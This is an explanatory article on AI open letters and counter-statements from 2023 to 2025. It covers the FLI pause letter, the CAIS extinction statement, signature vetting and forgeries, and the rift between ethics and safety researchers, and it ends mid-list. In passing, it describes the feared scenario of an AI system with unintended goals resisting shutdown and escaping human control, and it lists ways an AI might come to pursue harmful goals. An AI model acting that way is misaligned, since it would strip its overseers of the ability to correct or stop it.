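# Open letters and red-line appeals on AI that sought both ethics and safety signatories, 2023–2025

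## Two groups of researchers and the statements that tried to join them

Between March 2023 and October 2025, campaigners, scientists and employees of AI companies published a series of open letters and statements about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The influence of an open letter depends at least as much on who signs it as on what it says, and the organisers of several of these texts wanted signatures from two groups of researchers who rarely work together. One group studies the harm that AI already does, and the other fears that AI will one day cause mass death or escape human control. A cross-camp statement is one for which organisers seek signatures from both groups. Some of these statements provoked counter-statements, in which other people publicly disputed the priorities or framing of the original.

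### The two groups

Present-harm researchers are scholars and advocates who work mainly on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and disinformation. They typically worry, for example, that a biased or inaccurate algorithm will deny a patient life-saving care. A typical institution is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. Many of them publish at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) or the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), peer-reviewed conferences that both date from 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used the complete proceedings of both conferences, a total of 1,775 papers, as its sample of AI ethics.

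Catastrophic-risk researchers mainly study the risk that AI will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They typically worry that developers will build a very capable system with goals nobody intended, and that it will resist being switched off because that would prevent it from reaching those goals. A typical institution is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco. These researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own, and much of their newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore had to assemble their sample from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A scholar who reads only conference proceedings will miss much of the argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

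Most people call the two fields "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Luke Thorburn and co-authors (2023), in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, object to both labels because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are on the catastrophic-risk side, and discrimination is a safety issue for anyone subjected to it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes dropping the alternative labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years.

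The two fields also have different origins. Present-harm research came out of critical theory, the sociology of science and technology, and studies of algorithmic bias. Catastrophic-risk research goes back to mid-twentieth-century worries about controlling machines, and took its modern form from the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many of its researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how these origins affect the way each group explains an AI system's failures. Catastrophic-risk researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while present-harm researchers look at the institutions that built the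 system and the historical inequities in its data.

By early 2023 the two groups were on bad terms. The journalist Kelsey Piper had written in Vox the previous August, in a passage republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2022), that the camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other". In November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, told a Texas audience that they "despise each other". The underlying disagreement was about probability. Catastrophic-risk researchers generally expected that someone would eventually build autonomous systems beyond human control, while present-harm researchers mostly thought the chance of this was negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. Anyone who thinks the danger is negligible will see money and attention spent on it as taken from people whom AI is hurting now, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction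 argument. Thorburn and co-authors also catalogued personal grievances at the end of 2023. Companies had fired some present-harm researchers for raising problems, and often then invested heavily in the rival field. Catastrophic-risk researchers complained that critics called them fearmongers or likened them to a religion without answering their arguments.

Häggström expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He places himself mostly on the safety side, so his reading deserves some caution. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, since a person who fears extinction may think research on bias less urgent but has little reason to think it harmful.

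The two groups mostly ignored each other in their research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 papers from both fields, published up to July 2025, for how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly confrontational. Disengagement is weak evidence of hostility, since a paper on credit scoring has no reason to mention extinction, but it fits Roytburg and Miller's finding that over 80% of collaborations stayed inside one field. One exception was the Institute for Advanced Study's AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which sent policy recommendations to governments in June 2023. It brought together people who agreed that present harms and neglected future risks both needed urgent attention. Plenty of researchers also fit neither description, as Thorburn and co-authors insist.

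### How an open letter is made

An organiser, usually a small non-profit, writes the first draft. The best-known of these texts, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was written by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has campaigned since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. FLI's staff consulted the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), everyone else first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. Nearly all the signers could therefore only accept or decline a finished text.

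Before publication, organisers privately recruit the first signatories, whose names give the text its initial authority. This can take far longer than the writing. One organiser of the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines recalled, in the forum discussion under *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* (2025), that some colleagues had expected to finish within ten days of that February's AI summit in Paris. The call launched in late September. The delay let the organisers test their wording on early signatories and learn which phrases would deter people from signing.

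Organisers publish these statements as press events and put the most famous names first. CAIS opened its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) with two winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the heads of two leading AI companies. The organisers of the red-lines call had the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announce it at a high-level United Nations meeting, according to their *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

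Organisers decide who can sign. FLI let anyone sign the pause letter. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement". The committee that runs FAccT published a sign-on form for its own scholars and practitioners. These differences make raw totals hard to compare, because three hundred invited dignitaries are a different kind of support from thirty thousand members of the public.

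The last step is checking names, which ought to happen before anything is published. FLI sends each signer a verification email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the entry. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also had direct contact with the person or the person has made a public declaration. CAIS confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. The red-lines organisers review every submission before publishing it, which can take two days.

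Someone shared FLI's pause letter on social media while it was still under press embargo, and false names were added to the list. Pirate Wires (2023), in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found Bill Gates near the top, along with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose work the letter sought to pause. FLI called both signatures fake and removed them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023) cited reports of two more fake signatures, for Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. FLI then tightened its vetting and stated that all the names at the top of the list were genuine.

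### What a signature means

This kind of check can show that someone signed but not what they meant by signing, and signatories have meant at least three different things.

Some people sign a statement only if they agree with every line. There is a good reason for this standard, because readers may later hold a signer to any clause. Someone who signs a call for companies to write reliable safety rules during a pause, and later denies that anybody knows how to write such rules, will look careless or insincere. People with this standard sometimes refuse to sign texts they like. *On the FLI Open Letter* (2023) records that Yudkowsky called the pause letter a step in the right direction and was glad that others were signing, but did not sign it himself.

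Signing can also mean, more loosely, that the signer has reservations about parts of the text but would rather it succeeded. Organisers tend to assume signers mean this. FLI wrote that not all signatories of the pause letter agreed with it "a hundred percent", and that this was fine. The organisers of the red-lines call similarly caution that the answers they publish beside it may not match each signatory's views.

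Others sign to get companies, regulators or the public to notice a problem, and use the specific demand as a means to that end. Struckman and Kupiec report in Communications of the ACM that many of the pause-letter signers they interviewed did this. A newspaper that reports "thousands of experts demand a pause" wrongly treats every signature as support for the literal demand.

Organisers can narrow the gap between the two groups by shortening the statement, because fewer claims give signers fewer reasons to object. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, gave roughly this reason for keeping his organisation's 2023 statement to one sentence. He told the New York Times that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* (2023). Vague wording can also help. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi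 Mowshowitz (2026) credits a later letter from AI company staff with leaving out the full scale of the danger, so that people could sign without endorsing any particular view of it. However, readers can infer little about what signers would support next from their agreement with such a short or vague statement.

### Common knowledge

Two of the statements had the declared purpose of showing how many people shared a concern, whereas a petition normally aims at a decision by somebody in power. CAIS wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. FLI used the same phrase in its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) about the number who "oppose a rush to superintelligence" (AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks).

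The term "common knowledge" comes from philosophy and game theory. A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when every member knows it, and common knowledge when every member also knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten professors each privately think that AI could cause human extinction, and each believes the other nine would laugh. If a pollster tells each of them in confidence that all ten agree, they have mutual knowledge, but speaking up still feels risky because none can be sure that the others have heard the result. If a newspaper they all read prints the ten names, most of that risk goes away, because each professor knows that the others have seen the list and that they know everyone else has too.

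Some people worried about catastrophic risk feared ridicule. Thorburn and co-authors quote a complaint that anyone who raised the subject would "be mocked and treated like a crazy person" and might lose job prospects. Hendrycks described the 2023 statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

For this purpose the list of names matters more than the text above it, so a forged signature does unusual damage because readers who have caught one fake will wonder about the rest. Mixed motives for signing are also a problem. If half the signers only wanted to draw attention, everyone learns that these people signed, but not what they believe. A public list also makes it obvious when few present-harm researchers have signed, but it doesn't show whether the others refused, never heard of the statement or weren't invited.

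### The main statements, March 2023 to October 2025

Two of the statements have official dates earlier than their public release. The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the public learned of it about a week later. It had more than 1,100 names by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) covered it. FLI's index of its letters dates the superintelligence statement to 22 September 2025, a month before the launch. The index also lists two lesser-known letters that addressed both present and future dangers. FLI wrote one with Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, and the other with The Elders, a group of former world leaders.

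DAIR published one counter-statement, the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), written by the researchers whose well-known critical paper on language models FLI had cited in the pause letter. The FAccT leadership and members of its community issued another during the conference's June 2023 meeting in Chicago, as VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* (2023) reported.

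| Date | Statement | Organiser | Core demand | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Future of Life Institute | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI companies; governments if companies fail to act |
| 31 March 2023 | Statement on the "AI pause" letter (counter-statement) | DAIR | Regulate for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices | Regulators |
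| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | No named addressee; experts, policymakers and the public |
| June 2023 | Statement on AI Harms and Policy (counter-statement) | FAccT leadership | Use the tools that existing research already offers | Policymakers |
| 25 October 2023 | AI Licensing for a Better Future | Encode Justice and Future of Life Institute | Adopt three US policies against current and future harms | US policymakers |
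| 14 February 2024 | Letter on long-view leadership | The Elders and Future of Life Institute | Act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI | World leaders |
| February 2024 | Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain | Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley | Pass laws against harmful deepfakes | Lawmakers |
| March 2024 | A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation | Academic researchers | Protect outsiders who test AI systems in good faith | AI companies |
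| June 2024 | A Right to Warn about Advanced AI | Current and former employees of AI companies | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation | AI companies |
| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | Agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026 | Governments |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No named addressee; governments and the public |

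## A pause: the letter of March 2023 and what its signers meant

The main text of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* fills less than two pages. In it, the Future of Life Institute called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, earlier that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a pause.

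FLI based its case on the race between companies to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines fill the media with propaganda, and whether they should automate every job, even the fulfilling ones. It also asked whether they should build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. FLI held that such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and FLI answered that this point had arrived.

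Companies and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also listed seven things for developers and policymakers to set up in the meantime: dedicated regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large stocks of computing hardware, watermarks for AI-generated content, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

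### Wording for two groups

Nearly every part of the letter has something for each group of researchers.

| Part of the letter | Likely to appeal to present-harm researchers | Likely to appeal to catastrophic-risk researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening questions | Propaganda, lost jobs | Nonhuman minds, loss of control |
| Complaint about developers | "Unelected tech leaders" take the decisions | Developers cannot control what they build |
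| Goals for research | Accurate, transparent systems | Aligned, loyal systems |
| Policies | Liability, auditing, watermarks | Tracking of computing power, money for safety research |
| Works cited | "Stochastic Parrots" | Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |

The citation of "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, caused the most trouble. FLI supported the letter's opening claim, that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, with a footnote citing twelve works. The footnote is alphabetical, so "Stochastic Parrots" came first, directly above Bostrom. The paper concerns the harms of ever-larger language models, and Bender objected on launch day that those harms had "never been about 'too powerful AI'" (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*).

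The letter also leaves out much of what present-harm researchers study. It does not contain the words "discrimination", "bias" or "surveillance", and it does not mention the low-paid workers who label training data. The Future of Life Institute later raised some of these topics, calling discrimination, bias and environmental damage "deeply concerning" in its FAQ of 31 March. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the institute's brief for governments published on 12 April, mentioned discrimination in its first paragraph. By then, Bender and others had already publicly rejected the letter.

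The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes mainly about catastrophic risk, was "very confident" that FLI mixed the two kinds of danger on purpose. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* he reasoned that a pause in training was the one available step that could help prepare for dealing with either danger. Notes to an interview with him, The Futurati Podcast's *Should we halt progress in AI?*, described the motive more bluntly as a wish "to boost sign-on". This is an outsider's inference from the letter's text and signatories, but it fits what FLI's own people said at the launch press conference, where the same speakers talked in terms of both dangers. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, warned that humans might gradually lose control of civilisation, and immediately added that they were losing it to unelected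 people in technology companies.

### What a pause would have stopped

A pause, in FLI's sense, is a temporary halt by all leading developers to training runs that would produce a system more powerful than GPT-4. Because it covers only those runs, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, fine-tuning it and connecting it to other software, and anyone could have kept training smaller models. FLI stressed that it was asking very few companies to stop anything. The definition is harder to apply than it sounds.

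Suppose a company uses half as much computing power as GPT-4 needed, but has better methods, and its model beats GPT-4 on most tests. If "powerful" refers to ability, the company has broken the pause, but it could only discover this after training the model. FLI's FAQ avoids this problem by proposing a limit on the total computation in a training run, as a stand-in for power. By that measure, the company has complied with the pause even though its new model is more capable than GPT-4.

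Only OpenAI knew exactly where the threshold lay, because it had not published how much computation GPT-4 took. FLI's April brief relied on an outside estimate of about eight times the computation used for the next closest model, Google's Minerva. If that estimate was roughly right, the pause would chiefly have restrained OpenAI, while its rivals could have kept training until they caught up. FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to do so. Meanwhile, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, in which case it could have complied for a while without changing its plans.

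FLI was even vaguer about verification and, as Kahn noted, asked for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. The April brief proposed that governments monitor data centres, that cloud providers check their customers' identities, and that chips carry firmware that alerts regulators to large unauthorised training runs. This is a serious scheme, and computing power is a sensible thing to monitor because advanced chips come from few suppliers. But the necessary laws and chips could hardly have been ready in time to police a six-month pause that was supposed to start at once, so at least at first everyone would have had to trust the companies' assurances.

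Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who signed the letter, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because each AI company would doubt that the others were pausing. If the companies did not pause, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who opposed the letter, thought only governments could enforce a pause, but that it would be terrible policy for them to halt a technology they did not understand.

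The last hard case is what happens after six months. Training resumes if the protocols are ready, but the letter can be read in two ways if they are not. "At least 6 months" sets a minimum, after which companies might reasonably start again. But FLI also wanted nobody to build a powerful system without good reason to believe that it would do more good than harm and that its risks could be managed, and a company without protocols has no such reason. FLI's April brief resolved the ambiguity by describing the demand as a pause "until" companies have protocols that make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Someone who signed in March for a six-month pause had therefore supported a demand that FLI, three weeks later, described in terms that set no end date.

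### Objections from people who feared catastrophe

In an article for TIME on 29 March, the day most people first heard of the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he had not signed it. He thought FLI understated the danger and asked for too little. FLI had written about "human-competitive" AI, but he thought the critical event would be the arrival of AI smarter than humans, which he expected to kill everyone on Earth under anything like current conditions. He thought making such a system safe might take thirty years or more, and he knew of no plan that a six-month pause would make workable. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, without exceptions for governments or militaries, and wrote that states should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Nate Soares, who ran the research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, largely agreed with him but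 signed the letter.

Mowshowitz objected instead to the standard of proof. A developer can try to show that a system won't escape human control, but it is much harder to show in advance that a new technology's effects will be positive once jobs and public debate are included. He doubted that any technology with large social effects had ever met that standard. He therefore considered the requirement close to a ban, and wanted anyone who favoured a ban to say so openly. He would have required developers to show that a system could be contained before building it, and to publish risk assessments before releasing it. He expected the pause itself to have very little effect on the pace of progress, since companies would go on collecting data and improving their methods, but he valued it as practice in cooperation. If laboratories would one day have to stop together, they should learn how while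 the stakes were low.

I find this the more telling of the two criticisms, because it identifies a cost of writing for both groups.

FLI had to set a broad test to cover both lost jobs and human extinction in one demand, and that breadth made the test harder for any AI system to pass.

Mowshowitz also reported other people's worry that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so the first training run afterwards might produce a larger and more dangerous jump than steady progress would have. He considered this a real problem for a long pause but not for one of six months. The worry would therefore still apply if the pause had no end date, as FLI's April brief implied.

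### Collecting the names

FLI had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures personally in the weeks before publication. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were the first two names on the list, and Elon Musk, who had given FLI $10 million in 2015, appeared a few names later. Employees of Microsoft and Google DeepMind signed, but nobody from OpenAI did. A few ethics scholars also signed.

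Forged signatures still appeared after FLI first tried to remove them. FLI told Pirate Wires that it had tightened its checks, but Altman's name then appeared again, and the rapper Ja Rule was listed near the top. Several people working in AI told the site they were shocked by some of the names and that the list seemed "basically impossible to vet". FLI then stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up with checking them, but kept collecting them.

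That backlog probably explains why the published totals differ. On 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) counted more than 1,800 signatures. FLI's FAQ of the same date claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which together make more than 3,300. FLI gave a total of more than 20,000 in its April brief and 27,565 on 5 May. But Vice had reported more than 30,000 in the first week, and two MIT students who studied the signers reported more than 50,000 by late May. The higher figures may include names that FLI had not yet checked. FLI's own dated count is the safest to use.

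Some genuine signers qualified their support within days. Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was "the best idea". FLI's April brief nevertheless quotes him urging companies to "take a pause for the good of everyone". The psychologist Gary Marcus said the letter was imperfect but had the right spirit.

### Why people signed

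The best evidence on what signers meant comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), which those two students researched for a course in the spring of 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%. They interviewed 21 people and got written answers from the rest. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

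Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. A large majority did not accept the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a prominent computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Some did want a pause, including the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who thought it would be wise to give everybody a chance to breathe.

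These signers all believed that companies were developing AI too fast, and they hoped the letter would influence somebody. Reiner thought it gave cautious companies "some cover", since a firm that slows down alone risks losing its market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had regulators in mind, and said that they would make a difference even though a thousand signatures would not. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market, and for that purpose it hardly mattered whether he agreed with its lines.

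Their worries covered far more ground than the letter did:

- Developers cannot explain how their models reach an answer, and may not get what they want when they give a model a goal. Several signers regarded releasing such models to the public as bad engineering.
- Models spread convincing falsehoods, which could sway elections and leave people unable to trust what they read.
- Users become emotionally attached to chatbots.
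- Criminals and states can use AI for phishing, voice-cloning fraud, toxic chemicals and war.
- Workers may lose jobs faster than they can retrain.
- Technology companies exploit poorly paid content moderators and data labellers in poorer countries, and export the values of a narrow group of designers.
- A few companies are gathering wealth and power to rival that of states.
- Training and running large models uses a lot of energy and water, though very few signers raised this.

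Much of this list would fit a conference on AI's present harms. Winfield was angry about the treatment of Kenyan content moderators, the kind of harm critics accused the letter of ignoring. But the study has no heading for discrimination, which is central to present-harm research. By contrast, James Koppel, a software researcher, feared extinction most and thought nobody should build systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that they would wipe out humanity. He and Vardi signed the same text, and the list of signatories did not show how their views differed.

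The study has serious limits, most of which Struckman and Kupiec state themselves. It is a class paper without peer review, and the sample is tiny. Three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and signers with doubts may have had more reason to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. Extra emails to MIT addresses skewed the sample further. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism and with no pause in sight, when signers could easily say they had never expected one. The study therefore cannot establish what share of the early signers rejected the letter's main demand, or what the many thousands who signed later thought. It does show that some eminent signers rejected it, because they said so under their own names and approved how the students presented them.

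The class paper is a better source than the shorter article that the pair later published for computing professionals. The article adds no new interviews, leaves out the named quotations, including Vardi's, and strengthens two claims. In the class paper, "most interviewees" mentioned job losses, with varying degrees of concern, whereas the article describes experts as "universally concerned". The article also describes all 37 contributors as signatories, but the class paper quotes at least one person who had not signed, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, and lists him among its contributors.

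### No pause

No company paused. On launch day OpenAI, Microsoft and Google made no comment, and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, called the debate helpful but promised nothing. In June Musk told a conference in Paris that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record, according to Fortune (2023). *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that by September companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI.

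Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that month that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he said were caught in a "race to the bottom". Yet FLI's FAQ, published two days after the launch, had said "the central hope" was that competing companies would pause and coordinate. FLI could hope for a pause without expecting one, but journalists and critics were entitled to take the demand literally.

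FLI could point to some influence on governments and international bodies. It wrote that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press member states for faster progress on its AI ethics principles. It is harder to know whether any company slowed down. Reiner believed companies had, but admitted that nobody could tell whether they would have rushed even more without the letter.

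Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter in 2023 but was glad it existed. In October 2025, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he called welcoming it "a mistake". He thought the letter had weakened the Center for AI Safety's better statement two months later. He also wrote that opponents had spent years using the pause letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, by claiming that such a person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now.

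He gives no measurements, and the first charge is hard to reconcile with the later statement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, so any damage the pause letter did was not from scaring them off. The second charge is more plausible. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews make the mockery look especially unfair, since several people who signed the letter had not wanted a pause either. But FLI had asked for one in the letter's first sentence, and opponents could criticize that request without knowing what the signers privately thought.

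## Extinction: the one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that did not call for a pause. In it, the Center wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It put this task "alongside" work on other "societal-scale" dangers, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Center timed the release for a meeting in Sweden where American and European officials were due to discuss AI regulation.

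### Origins and drafting

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he "initiated" the statement. A week after the launch, the Center for AI Safety described the text as its own work in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. Both accounts can be true if Krueger had the idea and the Center's staff chose the words.

Krueger also told the committee that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field. The Center for AI Safety wrote more mildly in its preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It hoped a succinct statement would remove that obstacle and "open up discussion". The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The text then reached the large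 AI companies, where some employees signed.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the Center kept the statement short because it had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which "dilutes the message". He also told Fortune that "people might object to small details" in a longer statement, as Meyer reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023).

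If each of 30 proposals put off only 5% of otherwise willing signers, and these objections were independent, only about a fifth of those signers (0.95 to the power of 30, or 21%) would accept the whole list. The real loss would be smaller, because the same people often object to several proposals and because many people sign texts they partly reject, as some had just done with the pause letter. But a company's lawyers are likely to read every clause, and the Center wanted company heads to sign.

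### What a signer agreed to

DW observed that the Center had not specified the risks, their severity, any remedy or who should act. Signing the statement still meant accepting a few claims.

| Phrase | What a signer accepts | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Mitigating" | People can reduce the danger | By how much, by what means and at whose expense |
| "the risk of extinction" | The chance is above zero | How far above zero, and when |
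| "from AI" | AI would be a cause | Whether an AI system acts alone or a person uses it |
| "should be a global priority" | The problem deserves serious effort across the world | Its rank among other priorities, including AI's present harms |
| "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war | It belongs in the same class of problems | Whether it is as likely, as near or as bad |

"Mitigating" sets a low bar. Extinction has no milder form, so mitigating the risk can only mean making extinction less likely, and cutting the chance from 10% to 9% would count. Someone who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI can therefore sign alongside a company head who thinks the safest course is for careful people to build it first.

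The signers' estimates of the risk vary. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a broader category than extinction. The word "extinction" is narrow. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a hundred million people, it would be one of the worst disasters in history but would not bring humanity close to extinction.

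On the day the statement came out, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan, who studies AI's effects on society, responded to its wording in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They found "from AI" ambiguous but thought it implied an autonomous system that turns on people. In their view, a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could do the same damage much sooner.

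The Center had not meant to exclude such people. Shortly before the launch, it had published a discussion of four ways Yoshua Bengio thought an AI might come to pursue goals that clash with humanity's interests. In DW's summary, the main one was a malicious person giving the AI harmful instructions. An AI might also be given a badly specified goal, adopt harmful subgoals while pursuing a harmless one, or become more selfish under something like evolutionary pressure. A signer could therefore have been worried about people misusing AI, although few newspaper readers would have guessed this.

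Lazar and colleagues objected more strongly to "global priority". They held that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. If the signers believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. Lazar and colleagues thought most signers instead expected runaway AI only after a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. In that case, they argued, the harms already under way should come first. They also asked why anyone should trust people to handle future risks if those people would not do the hard work on present ones.

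The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed, in effect replied to Meyer. He had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped that it might deal with one of these challenges in time. A problem's urgency depends on how long the preparations take as well as how near the danger is, and international agreements take many years, which is a good reason to start early. This does not show that extinction should come before discrimination or surveillance, but nobody who signed had said that it should. The dispute therefore comes back to the distraction argument, which the Center's sentence doesn't cover.

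"Alongside" could mean only that AI belongs on the list of dangers governments should plan for, or that it is as grave as nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety encouraged the stronger reading with its press release headline, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Lazar and colleagues also noticed that climate change was missing from the comparison, even though McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock had both signed.

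### What the Center gained and gave up

Unlike the pause letter, the new statement had Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei near the top of its list of signatories. Of the first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's page in January 2026, 20 were people at companies that develop AI, including five from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind. The Center's press release noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia, and from fields including law, economics, pandemics and nuclear science.

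Meyer thought the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for Altman and Amodei, since it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. Altman's conduct that month partly supports this. He had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, though he later softened the threat. But he had also asked the US Senate for regulation, and he supported government licences for the most advanced models and an international safety agency. The Center could probably have included some policy without losing him, but only one he already liked.

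Present-harm researchers gained much less from the sentence. It doesn't mention bias, labour or surveillance, and the only policy question it raises is how much priority to give a danger that many of them thought remote or imaginary. The linguist Emily Bender, who had already rejected the pause letter, tweeted that people should worry about the "real harms" companies were causing, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Others objected to the company heads signing it. Meyer, who was sceptical about extinction, added that a risk can be "societal-scale" without killing everyone, and gave the example of social media's effects on mental health and social bonds.

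The Center did address present harm, but in texts that nobody was asked to sign. It wrote in the press release that dealing with the damage AI was already doing was "crucial". In its newsletter a week later it listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation as further risks, and hoped for "a broad coalition". It had just published a one-page document, the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, which backed three proposals:

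- Developers of general-purpose AI should be legally liable for harm and unable to escape through a disclaimer. This came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects.
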